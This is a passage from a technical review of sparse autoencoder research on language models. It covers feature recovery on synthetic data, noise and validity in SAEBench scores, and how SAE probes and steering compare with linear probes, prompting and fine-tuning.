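Synthetic data allow a more direct test of whether good reconstruction means good features. Korznikov and colleagues generated 100-entry activation vectors from 3,200 true features, with an average of 20 active per vector. They gave each SAE 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, so its dictionary size and sparsity matched the data. They counted a feature as recovered if its similarity to some decoder vector was above 0.8.

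In the more realistic version, some features were far more common than others. All four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7% to 9%, almost all among the most common.

When all features were equally common, the difference was even larger. The same three designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200. TopK recovered 99.9%, so the data contained enough information to find the features, and the other designs converged to different solutions. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that a strict limit on the number of active features per token leaves less room for such alternatives.

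TopK's advantage did not carry over to Gemma 2 2B, where partly random TopK SAEs also scored close to the trained one. The synthetic features were independent of each other, unlike a language model's, so the exact percentages are weak evidence about real SAEs.

The team therefore also used the more realistic synthetic data in SynthSAEBench, by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso. It has 16,384 true features, and about two-thirds of them form trees in which a specific feature can appear only with its more general parent. The table gives the results at k = 20. Recovery here is the average similarity between each true feature and its closest latent.

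| Design | Explained variance | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 |

Explained variance ranked the four designs correctly, but an SAE that explains 80% of the variance may still match the true features poorly. SAEs scored higher in Chanin's audit on the same synthetic data, with average similarities between 0.56 and 0.79. His SAEs had 4,096 latents, and he averaged over latents instead of true features, so features that the SAE had too few latents to represent did not lower the score.

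### SAEs trained on random models

Another check is to train SAEs in the same way, but on a language model with random weights instead of trained ones. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) did this with Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. One version replaced all the weights with random numbers that had the same average and variance as the originals. Another did the same but kept the trained vectors that represent the input tokens. A third used the model as it was before any training.

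In one control, every occurrence of a token got a fresh random vector, so the model's input carried no consistent information. For each SAE, a language model described 100 latents, then used the descriptions to judge whether the right tokens were marked in other passages.

On the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored near chance. The usual reconstruction measures were often similar for the two versions too. The gap between trained and random versions was wider on the smallest models. This fits an earlier result by Bricken and colleagues, who found clearly different interpretability scores for a trained one-layer model and a random one.

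A likely explanation is that a random model still gives the same word a similar vector each time it appears. An SAE can then learn a latent for that word, and "fires on the word X" is an easy description to get right. To test for this, Heap and colleagues measured how widely a latent's activity is spread over different tokens. If p₁, p₂, … are the shares of its total activation that fall on each token, the spread is the entropy

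−(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

The entropy of a latent's activations across tokens is 0 if it fires on a single token and ln 4, about 1.4, if it fires equally on four. In trained models, the entropy rose in later layers, as we would expect if the latents there respond to more abstract properties. It stayed low in random models, whose latents were easy to describe because they were simple.

The result is therefore weaker evidence against SAEs than it may appear. An earlier version of the paper was titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, and the new title limits the claim to the scores. Heap and colleagues accept that some latents in trained models clearly reflect learned computation.

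Other measures do separate trained models from random ones. Gerasimov and colleagues found that far fewer latents recurred across seeds when GPT-2 had random weights. In chess-playing models, Karvonen and others found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues reply that chess differs from text because many meaningful concepts in text are rare, so even the input has the sparse structure that SAEs are designed to find, whereas useful chess concepts need not be rare.

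Automated interpretability may also reward sparsity itself. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) applies the score to neurons in language models that allow only a few neurons to fire at once. These neurons averaged 0.866, compared with 0.667 for neurons in an equally wide model without the limit and 0.5 for guessing. Sparse neurons may be more interpretable, as the paper concludes, but a unit that fires on a few similar passages is also easier to describe than one that fires on half of all text, whether or not it matters to the model's computation.

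### How much does a score vary when nothing changes?

Most SAEBench scores involve random choices, such as which latents or texts to sample. Chanin scored the same 65,000-latent Gemma Scope SAE five times, changing only the evaluation seed, so any difference between the results is noise.

He then worked out how far apart two SAEs must score before we can trust the difference. If a single score has a standard deviation of s, the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of s√2. With a large number of runs, we could multiply this by 1.96 to get a threshold that noise alone would exceed only 5% of the time. Because s comes from only five runs, the right multiplier is 2.78, which gives

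minimum reliable difference = 2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93s

| Score | Average | Standard deviation | Minimum reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing, one latent, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| SCR, N = 10 | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| Probing, one latent, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| TPP, N = 50 | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |
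| SCR, N = 500 | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |

The threshold for TPP with 50 latents switched off is almost as large as the score. Published differences are often smaller than these thresholds. For example, the 3.4-point fall in probing accuracy that Ghosh and colleagues measured on Qwen3-8B could be due to chance, if the noise there is similar to that on Gemma 2 2B. The noise differs by up to about a factor of two between SAEs, so Chanin recommends recalculating the threshold for close comparisons.

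By his formula, averaging three runs per SAE lowers the threshold to about 2.3s, and averaging five lowers it to about 1.5s. (The paper gives 1.6s and 1.0s, which don't follow from the formula.) These thresholds apply to two particular SAEs. A claim that one training method is better than another also has to allow for differences between training runs, which can be much larger.

### Scores that fall as training proceeds

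Chanin next trained four SAEs on Gemma 2 2B for 1.5 billion tokens, a BatchTopK and a Matryoshka SAE at both k = 50 and k = 100, and scored them repeatedly during training. We would expect a good quality score to rise as training continues, and most of the scores did.

With 50 or more latents switched off, SCR and TPP both declined during training for all four SAEs. SCR also declined for both BatchTopK SAEs with 10 latents switched off (N = 10), which Chanin treats as the standard setting. A team that relied on SCR at this setting would conclude that its SAE was getting worse with training.

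This might not be entirely due to a flaw in the score. Absorption can increase with training, as the previous section described, so an SAE may really get worse at separating some concepts. However, Chanin's tests on synthetic data suggest that the scores themselves are unreliable.

He trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench, using five designs at seven sparsity levels, and created synthetic versions of the probing, SCR and TPP tasks. For each score, he checked whether the SAEs that did better also had decoder vectors closer to the true features. The table gives the rank correlations, where 1 means that the score and the true quality rank the SAEs in the same order and −1 means they rank them in the opposite order.

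| Score | Few latents | More latents | Most latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing for single features (1, 4, 16) | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| TPP (10, 100, 500) | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| SCR (10, 100, 500) | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

TPP had essentially no relation to quality at N = 10. SCR tracked quality at N = 10, but at N = 500 better SAEs tended to get lower scores. Chanin also built a perfect SAE from the true features, and even at N = 10 it scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. When he changed how often or how strongly the synthetic features fired, the correlation between SCR and quality at N = 10 ranged from −0.10 to 0.90 among trained SAEs.

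Chanin concludes that researchers should avoid both scores. The evidence against SCR is strong, but it depends on one kind of synthetic data, and he notes that results on other kinds may differ. He could not check automated interpretability or RAVEL on synthetic data, since they need real language.

Probing did better, but a near-perfect probing score can't distinguish a good SAE from a mediocre one. Probes using 16 latents identified single features with over 99% accuracy on almost every SAE, although the SAEs' average similarity to the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

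### The best variant changes with the seed

Comparing two very different SAEs is easier than telling whether a small change to a recipe helps, which is what researchers more often want to know. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE that differed only in how many nested dictionary sizes they used at each training step. He trained each variant with three seeds, which gave 12 SAEs, and computed 34 scores for each SAE.

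On nine of the scores, including SCR and TPP at N = 10, each seed had a different best variant. A team that trained each variant once and compared them on one of these scores would have picked its winner largely by luck. If the winner were random, each seed would have a different one (4 × 3 × 2)/4³ = 37.5% of the time, or on about 13 of the 34 scores. The result is therefore what we would expect from scores that can't separate the variants, and Chanin presents it as an illustration, not as separate evidence.

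He instead split the variation in each score into differences between variants, between seeds, and between points in the same training run. Only seven of the 34 scores gave reliable evidence of a difference between variants. Four were basic measures, such as reconstruction error and the share of live latents. The other three were RAVEL and the 113-dataset probing scores with one latent and with five.

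The scores also gave inconsistent rankings. The average rank correlation between scores was 0.44 among the four very different SAEs from the previous experiment and 0.08 among the Matryoshka variants. Probing with one latent and probing with ten tended to rank the variants in opposite orders.

A variant that wins consistently is not necessarily better either. On TPP at N = 500, the same variant won with all three seeds, but this score falls during training. Reconstruction error was the most consistent measure, but synthetic tests by Korznikov and colleagues show that it can be a poor indicator of whether an SAE has found the true features.

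### Why probing on 113 datasets held up best

The 113-dataset version of probing did best overall in Chanin's audit, which he credits to two design choices. The first is the number of datasets. A score based on five datasets depends heavily on how a few latents happen to handle those concepts, so two SAEs with different seeds may differ by chance. With 113 datasets, many of these differences cancel out.

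The second is how the researcher trains the classifier. Cross-validation (repeatedly testing on held-out parts of the data) sets the strength of the penalty on the size of the classifier's weights separately for each task, so the results depend less on settings chosen in advance. SCR and TPP use fixed settings that strongly affect the results. In a test on the synthetic SAEs, changing the number of examples per training step from 16 to 64 lowered SCR's rank correlation with true quality from 0.79 to 0.54.

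In the Matryoshka experiment, the training seed accounted for 71% of the variation in single-latent probing scores on five datasets, and the variant accounted for 5%. On 113 datasets, the seed accounted for 8% and the variant for 27%. Most of the remaining variation was between points in the same training run.

The larger probing score ignores the decoder, and it separated the four very different SAEs less than half as well as reconstruction error did. The synthetic test that supports probing used a simpler classifier and artificial tasks, so it doesn't establish that scores on the 113 real datasets track feature quality in a language model. The probing score measures how well a few latents detect a concept but doesn't compare them with a classifier trained directly on the activations, so a high score doesn't show that the SAE is the best way to detect that concept.

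## Do sparse autoencoders beat simple probes and prompting on practical tasks?

The scores in the previous section mostly compare SAEs with one another. But a team that wants to detect a concept in a model's activations, or make the model write about a topic, can do so without an SAE by training a classifier directly on the activations, fine-tuning the model, or writing a prompt. In early 2025, three research groups compared SAEs with these simpler methods, which usually performed better. Later work on steering has narrowed the gap by choosing latents differently.

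### Adding SAE probes to a toolkit

A probe is a simple classifier that detects a concept from a model's activations. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) expected SAEs to help with probing. If latents correspond to meaningful concepts, a probe that uses a few of them is less able to fit accidental patterns in its training data than one that uses thousands of raw activation entries.

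The study used 113 yes-or-no tasks, ranging from simple ones, such as recognising the names of basketball players, to hard ones, such as telling whether a headline ran on the front page. For each text, the probes received Gemma 2 9B's activations on the last token at layer 20, where ordinary probes did best.

To build an SAE probe, they ran these activations through a Gemma Scope SAE and selected k latents (k = 16 or 128) in the same way as SAEBench's sparse probing score. They then fitted a logistic regression (a weighted sum turned into a probability) to those latents. SAEs with a higher L0 gave better probes, and dictionary size mattered little, so they used the highest available L0 at three dictionary sizes.

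The baselines were five ordinary methods trained on the raw activations: logistic regression, logistic regression on a compressed version of the activations, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and small neural networks. Each method had ten candidate settings.

If the team had tried many SAE probes and reported the best test score, some would have won by luck. It therefore asked what a practitioner would gain from having SAE probes available:

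1. Train all the ordinary probes, pick the one with the best AUC on validation data, and record its AUC on test data.
2. Add the SAE probes to the candidates and repeat the choice.
3. Subtract the first test AUC from the second.

Suppose the best ordinary probe has a test AUC (also called AUROC) of 0.90. An SAE probe does slightly better on the validation data, so the practitioner picks it, but its test AUC is 0.88. Including SAE probes among the options has then lowered the chosen probe's test AUC by 0.02.

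With up to 1,024 balanced training examples, the procedure picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test AUC fell slightly. This was not surprising, because an SAE loses some information and a probe with plenty of data needs little help to avoid overfitting. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore also tested four harder conditions:

- **Scarce data.** They trained on as few as 2 examples.
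- **Class imbalance.** They varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%.
- **Label noise.** They flipped up to half of the training labels at random.
- **Shifted data.** They trained on ordinary examples and tested on altered ones, for instance in another language, on eight tasks.

SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement in any of the first three conditions, even though the procedure picked them for up to 40 datasets. On shifted data, they often did worse than logistic regression. For the last two conditions, the researchers compared one SAE probe with logistic regression, because noisy or unshifted validation data would be unreliable for choosing a probe.

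A latent that looks good on the original data can fail on shifted data. A single latent detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 on English text, but its AUC fell to 0.64 when the prompts were translated into French. The latent responded much more to the English phrase than to its translations into other languages, and it did not fire on the French one at all. A label such as "mentions of living rooms" would not include this dependence on language.

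They also tried removing latents that looked irrelevant. A language model ranked the eight latents in a probe by how well their descriptions fitted the task, and the researchers kept only the best. On two tasks, this raised the AUC on shifted data by 0.024 and 0.052, much less than the probes had lost through the shift, so irrelevant latents explained only a small part of the drop.

The experiment used one layer for every task, which may have hurt SAE probes more than ordinary ones. The model may represent some concepts more cleanly at other layers, and an ordinary probe can compensate by combining many weak signals, which a probe with 16 latents can't do as well. Kantamneni and colleagues also point out that even an SAE that found the model's true features might offer only a small advantage in probing. The results are therefore better evidence about whether to use SAEs for probing than about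 whether their latents match the model's true features.

In a comparison of eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, using SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, probing accuracy rose slightly with publication date, but the trend was not statistically significant.

### How a better baseline removed most of an advantage

Kantamneni and colleagues found that several promising results for SAEs weakened when they improved the baseline. In the clearest example, they set out to explain Anthropic's 2024 report that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary probes on one dataset.

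Anthropic's probes used the whole text instead of the last token. They took each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text (max-pooling). This makes sense for a latent, because a single strong activation may be enough to show that the text contains a concept. Anthropic also max-pooled each entry of the raw activations in its baseline.

Max-pooling works badly on raw activations because an individual entry usually has no meaning of its own. Suppose a text has two tokens with activations (3, −1) and (−2, 4), and the concept lies along (0.8, −0.6). The first token matches the concept strongly, with a dot product of 2.4 + 0.6 = 3.0. Taking the maximum of each entry across the two tokens gives (3, 4), whose dot product with the concept is 2.4 − 2.4 = 0, so pooling removes the first token's signal.

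A better baseline can learn which tokens to look at. Kantamneni and colleagues trained an attention-pooled probe, which scores a text as

w₁(x₁ · v) + w₂(x₂ · v) + … + w_T(x_T · v)

where x_t is the activation vector of token t and v is the learned direction of the concept. The weights w_t add up to 1 and depend on how well each token matches a second learned vector, q. The probe can therefore give most of the weight to the few tokens that matter.

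| SAE probes | Ordinary probes | Tasks on which SAE probes won |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Max-pooled | Last token | 19.6% |
| Last token or max-pooled | Last token or attention-pooled | 8.7% |

In the second row, SAE probes win on nearly a fifth of tasks, nine times as often as in the first. Most of that gain came from giving the SAE probes the whole text while the ordinary probes got only one token. In the third row, both kinds of probe can use either.

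The percentages probably reflect very few wins, since they exactly match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46 tasks, although the paper reports using 60 tasks in this experiment. The final 8.7% is still four times the original figure, so SAE probes may have a small advantage on some tasks where the evidence is spread over a text. Kantamneni and colleagues also note that in a 2025 study where SAE probes won on safety-related datasets, the SAE probes read many tokens while the baselines read only one.

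### Google DeepMind's test on harmful requests

At about the same time, the Google DeepMind team that produced Gemma Scope tested whether SAE probes could detect unfamiliar kinds of harmful requests (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, March 2025). They chose this task because people outside interpretability care about it and because they thought SAEs might have an advantage.

They trained probes on layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B with 4,046 examples, then tested them on 3,850 examples from other datasets. Both sets included jailbreaks (wording meant to get round a model's refusals), with different ones in each. Some harmless examples contained harmful text, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous question, so a probe could not succeed by detecting alarming words alone.

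An ordinary linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 on the unfamiliar data. The best single latent did not separate even the training examples well. Probes with about 20 latents fitted the training data and did well on similar examples, but were distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. The team had expected the opposite, that a few meaningful latents would generalise better than a classifier using every entry.

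The original SAEs had been trained on little chat data, so the team trained them further on conversations, which closed only about half the gap. The team also trained linear probes on the SAE's entire reconstruction, which removes any problem with choosing latents. The AUROC of these probes was only 0.0018 lower than that of probes on the original activations on familiar test data, but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar data. The SAE had apparently discarded information that the probe needed to generalise. Further training on chat data reduced the gap on unfamiliar data only to 0.039.

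Smith and colleagues give several explanations for the rest of the gap. Harmful intent may not be a combination of a few simple concepts, so even a perfect SAE might need many latents to capture it. The SAE may also lack some relevant concepts or represent them badly, for example when absorption makes a latent miss cases it should detect. An SAE can also have a clean latent for a misleading cue, so a probe that uses few latents may still use the wrong ones.

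The team said this result alone would not have changed its plans, but other groups had found similar results for probing, steering and removing knowledge from models. The few successes it knew of mostly involved narrow tasks, such as stopping a model from writing regular expressions (a pattern-matching notation used in code), where SAEs beat baselines. The team concluded that the field had probably invested too much in SAEs. It gave basic SAE research a lower priority and turned to other topics, including test models built to deceive and comparisons between versions of a model.

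However, it wrote that it did not consider SAEs useless and would keep using them. In December 2025, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, a new open collection of SAEs and related tools for its Gemma 3 models. The release is consistent with the March decision, which was about how much effort to spend on improving SAEs.

### AxBench and the ranking of steering methods

Steering, unlike probing, tests whether a latent can change what the model writes. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with other steering methods at two layers each of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B and 9B. It used 500 concepts per layer, taken from the automated labels of Gemma Scope latents.

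For each concept, a method must make the model include the concept while still answering an ordinary instruction. For example, if the concept is the Golden Gate Bridge and the user asks where to go today, a good answer suggests places to visit and brings in the bridge. A language model rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 on whether it contains the concept, whether it relates to the instruction, and how fluent it is. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

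score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5. If any rating is 0, the overall score is 0, so a method can't do well by repeating the concept and ignoring the question. Steering strength therefore matters a great deal, because stronger steering made every method's answers less relevant to the instruction. Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths for each concept, chose the best on five instructions and measured the score on five others.

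The main methods were:

- **Prompting.** A language model writes an instruction to include the concept, which goes before the user's request.
- **LoRA.** This form of fine-tuning trains small additions to the model's weights on answers that contain the concept.
- **ReFT-r1.** Wu and colleagues' own method learns one direction that both detects and steers towards the concept.
- **Difference vector.** The researcher averages the activations on texts with the concept, subtracts the average on texts without it, and adds a multiple of the result to the model's activations.
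- **SAE.** The researcher adds a multiple of the decoder vector of the latent whose label supplied the concept.

The methods that learn from examples trained on 144 texts per concept, half with the concept and half without. The table averages results over the four layers. The last column comes from a separate test of how well each method detects a concept in text.

| Method | Steering score (0 to 2) | Share of concepts on which it beat the SAE | Detection AUROC |
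|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 94.5% | 0.929 |
| LoRA | 0.615 | 82.5% | Not tested |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 81.8% | 0.938 |
| Difference vector | 0.239 | 58.7% | 0.942 |
| SAE, latent with the concept's label | 0.165 | 50.0% | 0.695 |
| SAE, latent chosen with labelled texts | 0.157 | 48.8% | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 43.0% | 0.940 |

Two other forms of fine-tuning scored between prompting and LoRA. Prompting had a bigger lead on the larger model, where it averaged about 1.07, compared with about 0.71 on the smaller one. The difference vector also beat SAEs, but by much less than prompting did. Steering with a linear probe's direction did worse than SAEs.

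The linear probe was among the best methods for detection but among the worst for steering, so the direction that best separates two groups of texts may not change the model's output as intended. In the two SAE rows, choosing the latent with labelled texts raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917 but did not improve steering. Poor latent labels therefore caused much of the SAE's weakness as a detector.

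Every concept on the list comes from an SAE latent, which favours the SAEs because their dictionary should contain something relevant. But the automated label for a latent may be wrong. The SAE then has to steer towards a concept its latent does not represent, while the other methods learn the concept from examples or a prompt. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the labels often describe particular tokens instead of broader ideas, and that this explains at least part of the SAEs' poor result.

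### Choosing latents by what they do to the output

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argue that researchers had been choosing the wrong latents for steering. Researchers usually label a latent from the texts that activate it, which show what it detects. Steering depends on how the latent's decoder vector changes the model's behavior, and a latent can be good for detection but bad for steering, or the reverse.

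They measure this with an output score:

1. Use the model's final layer to convert the latent's decoder vector into scores for every token in the vocabulary, and keep the 20 highest-scoring tokens.
2. Give the model a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and amplify the latent while the model predicts the next word.
3. Find which of the 20 tokens now ranks highest among the model's predictions, and compute (1 − r/V) × p, where r is its rank, V is the vocabulary size and p is its probability.
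4. Subtract the same quantity for the model without steering.

If a latent's tokens are forms of "hair", and amplifying it makes one of them the model's top prediction with probability 0.8, its output score is about 0.8. Arad and colleagues describe a similar latent, and steering with it produced a natural sentence about a girl with messy hair. Another latent fired reliably on the word "primary" but had an output score of 0.000005. Steering strongly with it made the model repeat "school", as if continuing the phrase "primary school".

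They scored 100 random latents from every layer of the two Gemma models. Latents in early layers mostly detected words in the input, and high output scores appeared mainly in the last third of the model. Few latents scored high on both measures. Removing latents with output scores below 0.01 left about 40% of the sample and clearly improved the average steering result, while removing the same number at random did not.

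That first experiment is partly circular because it measured success by counting how many of the same 20 tokens appeared in the output. AxBench is a more independent test. The table shows the results on Gemma 2 9B alongside figures from Wu and colleagues.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, Wu and colleagues' result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, Arad and colleagues' rerun, all latents | 0.293 | 0.387 |
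| SAE, output score of at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| SAE, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement, which brings SAEs close to methods that learn from labelled examples. Part of that improvement came before they selected any latents. At layer 31, the rerun without filtering scored 0.387, which was 0.247 above the original result. The strictest filter added another 0.083, about a quarter of the total gain. At layer 20, the rerun added 0.102 and filtering added 0.253, about 70% of the total.

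The rerun used different instructions and a different language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to rate the answers. Arad and colleagues say both changes may have raised the scores. But the scores for prompting, LoRA and ReFT-r1 come from the original study, so they don't reflect these changes. If the new ratings were more generous, SAEs look closer to the other methods than they are.

The filter also removes concepts from the SAE average, because AxBench pairs each concept with one latent. The filtered SAE score therefore covers only concepts with a promising latent, while the other methods are scored on the full list. This score is useful to someone who can choose among many latents and wants one that works, but it is less informative about how often an SAE can steer towards a concept that the user needs.

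### Relabelling latents with tagged posts

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, changed the labels as well. They used posts from eleven forums on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites whose users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". They looked for latents that fired on a large enough share of the tokens in posts with a given tag, but rarely in other posts. For each forum, they kept the 50 best pairs of latent and tag in which the tag appeared on at least 50 posts and the latent had an output score of at least 0.001.

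They tested these pairs at layers 17 and 32 of Gemma 2 9B. For each pair, they generated answers to 20 instructions at 20 steering strengths, used some of the instructions to choose the best strength, and measured the score on the rest. They repeated this with different splits to reduce noise. They had adjusted the method on layer 32 and seven of the forums, so layer 17 and the other four forums were a fairer test.

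On several forums, the SAE's overall score was about equal to the LoRA result from AxBench, but prompting remained better. SAEs mostly closed the gap with prompting on whether the answer contained the concept, so they lost mainly because steering made the answers less fluent or less relevant. For example, when a latent for China was used to steer the answer to a question about sights in Montgomery, Alabama, the model wrote a guide to Beijing, which received the top rating for the concept and zero overall. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as "controlled damage" to the model and doubt that it is suitable for products.

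The method did not work on every model. With Llama 3.1 8B and the Llama Scope SAEs, they could not steer well.

### Where the improvement on steering comes from

Jørgensen and Hansen's experiments help separate four possible causes of the improvement: steering strength, SAE sparsity, the choice of latents, and the labels.

Tuning the steering strength seems to explain little. The researchers also tested 100 random latents with their existing automated labels and got results broadly consistent with the poor scores in AxBench. They say their method differs because it sets the strength separately for each latent, while AxBench used one value for all. But Wu and colleagues report in AxBench that they also chose the strength separately for each concept. The new study did use more instructions and repeated splits, which should make the chosen strength more reliable.

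Sparsity also made little difference to steering. The SAEs in the main experiment had an L0 of only about 10, and less sparse ones worked about as well. This is some evidence against the earlier suggestion that a very low L0 makes steering worse by mixing features together, at least for the latents that remain after this selection.

The selected latents steered better than random ones even with the old automated labels, so the choice of latents matters. The output score contributed only modestly, and most of the benefit came from picking latents that closely matched a tag. In AxBench, by contrast, using labelled texts to choose latents did not help. The results probably differ because AxBench fixed the concept and looked for the best latent, while Jørgensen and Hansen could drop every tag without a good match and keep the 50 pairs for which the SAE looked best.

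The labels matter too, but they also help other methods. Prompting scored higher on the Stack Exchange tags than on the AxBench concepts, probably because a tag like "baseball" is easier to work into an answer than a typical automated label. LoRA might also have improved on the tags, but the comparison uses its earlier score on the AxBench concepts, so these results don't show that SAEs would match LoRA on the same tags.

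The two replies show that AxBench underestimated how well some latents can steer, but neither shows that an SAE is the best way to steer towards a concept chosen in advance. A fair test would choose the concepts before anyone examines the SAE, tune every method on the same examples, and count a concept with no suitable latent as a failure for the SAE.

Researchers may still find better ways to select latents. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that, across several methods and tasks, the latents most strongly associated with a behaviour are not the best ones for steering. Latents with directions similar to that of a probe for the behaviour tended to work about equally well. This fits with feature splitting and suggests steering with a group of related latents instead of only the top scorers.

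### Are SAEs better at finding concepts than at using them?

Another response, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026), accepts the negative results but argues that they come from the wrong kind of task. It distinguishes acting on a known concept, as in probing and steering, from discovering an unknown one, as when someone asks what makes people click on a news headline.

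Their account explains why SAEs lose on known concepts. An SAE computes its latents from the activations, so they can't contain information about a concept that isn't already in the activations. A probe with enough training data can use all of that information directly. Prompting works well for steering because developers train models to follow instructions. But neither probes nor prompting can list candidate concepts for a researcher who doesn't know what to look for.

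In the headline example, a researcher trains an SAE on representations of the headlines, finds the latents that best predict clicks, and asks a language model to describe them. Each description becomes a hypothesis. Another of their examples is Anthropic's 2025 work tracing how a model completes a poem or adds two numbers, where the aim is to find which concepts the model uses along the way.

The distinction is reasonable, but it was made after the results were known, so it needs evidence from discovery tasks that include baselines. Kantamneni and colleagues ran two such comparisons, both on finding problems in datasets.

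The first involved CoLA, a standard collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One SAE latent seemed to fire on ungrammatical sentences, and many of the labels it disagreed with looked wrong. The researchers had three language models judge 1,000 sentences and took the majority view. By this measure, 25% of the labels were wrong. That may be too high, since an earlier check with native speakers found 13% disagreement.

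When the language models' judgements were used as the correct answers, the single latent and the probes trained on the original labels had about the same accuracy overall. On the sentences that CoLA had apparently mislabelled, however, the latent did best and ordinary logistic regression did worst. The latent must therefore have done worse than logistic regression on the correctly labelled sentences. It may have done better on the mislabelled ones because a probe learns some of the errors in its training labels, while an SAE latent is learned without labels.

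The SAE led the researchers to the labeling problem, but logistic regression could also have found it. When they looked at sentences that the regression classified as ungrammatical despite the official label, most were indeed ungrammatical.

The second dataset contained text written by people and by ChatGPT. One latent separated the two with an AUC of 0.82, but it fired mostly on punctuation. The researchers found that the AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space. A probe trained on this dataset could therefore appear to recognise AI writing when it was only detecting the last character. Again, the researchers could find the same flaw with an ordinary probe. Their logistic regression probe responded most strongly to punctuation when they ran it on 2.8 million tokens of general text.

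These results weaken the claim that SAEs allow discoveries other methods can't. They don't show that the methods are equally useful for discovery, because the researchers already knew what to look for from the SAE when they ran the baselines. An ordinary probe also gives only one direction per task, so if a dataset contains several misleading cues, the strongest may hide the others, while an SAE can list them as separate latents. Tools such as Neuronpedia, a website with labels and examples for published latents, also make discovery with SAEs quicker.

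Smith and colleagues had a similar experience in the harmful-request study, though they had no baseline to compare against. One of the latents that best separated their harmful and harmless examples seemed to respond to question marks. They then noticed that the harmless set contained questions, while the harmful examples were all instructions. They corrected the data and were not sure they would have noticed the problem with linear probes alone. The correction probably also improved the linear probe, which outperformed the SAE.

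The evidence from hypothesis generation is more favourable to SAEs. Movva, Peng and colleagues, who developed the headline method in 2025, reported that it found more hypotheses that held up on real data than approaches that ask a language model to propose them. The same group argues that SAEs are best at discovery, so an independent comparison would be valuable.

Some results also don't fit the distinction between discovery and known-concept tasks. A simple probe did well at finding mislabelled sentences, which is a discovery task. Steering towards a chosen topic is a known-concept task, yet carefully selected SAE latents came close to fine-tuning on it. Peng and colleagues say that SAEs may still prove useful for known concepts. Their argument is more convincing as advice to search with an SAE first, then train a probe for anything worth monitoring.

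Searching with an SAE still depends on accurate labels. In the probing study, one latent identified places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989, but its automated description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". A researcher searching only the descriptions for Italy would have missed it, and might have misinterpreted it when it fired.

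## How can a researcher test whether a finding survives these choices?

The right test depends on what the researcher concluded. A claim about a single latent can fail when the autoencoder is retrained with a different seed, but a claim about the whole dictionary may still hold even if every latent in it is different.

### Testing whether a feature exists

Suppose a team finds a latent that fires on apologies and wants to claim that the language model has a feature for them. Before training more SAEs, the team should write down the latent, its label and the rule for recognising a counterpart in another SAE. Otherwise it could report only the latents that happened to recur, or lower the threshold until they did. The test has five steps:

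1. Train several SAEs that differ from the original only in their seed, drawing the starting weights separately for each.
2. In each new SAE, find the latent whose decoder vector is most similar to the original's, and check that the similarity passes the threshold.
3. On text that none of the SAEs trained on, check that the two latents fire on the same tokens and about equally strongly.
4. Remove each latent's contribution from the model's activations in turn, and compare the changes in the model's output.
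5. Repeat the test with larger and smaller dictionaries, and with higher and lower L0.

Nearest-neighbour matching is usually enough for step 2. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* reports that, on GPT-2, nearest-neighbour matching picked out almost the same recurring latents as one-to-one matching (overlap 0.978).

Steps 3 and 4 catch pairs that agree only in direction. For step 3, a team can use Li's formula from earlier, 1 + r² − 2rcρ. If the decoder similarity c and the activation similarity ρ are both 0.9 and the latents are equally strong (r = 1), the difference between their contributions is 2 − 1.62 = 0.38, which exceeds Li's limit of 0.25. If both are 0.95, the difference is 0.195 and the pair passes. This calculation only requires running the model up to the SAE's layer, so a team can screen every pair with it and reserve the removal test, which takes more compute, for the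 latents it makes claims about. The screen makes some errors, and one persisted when Li repeated the test on a new set of images.

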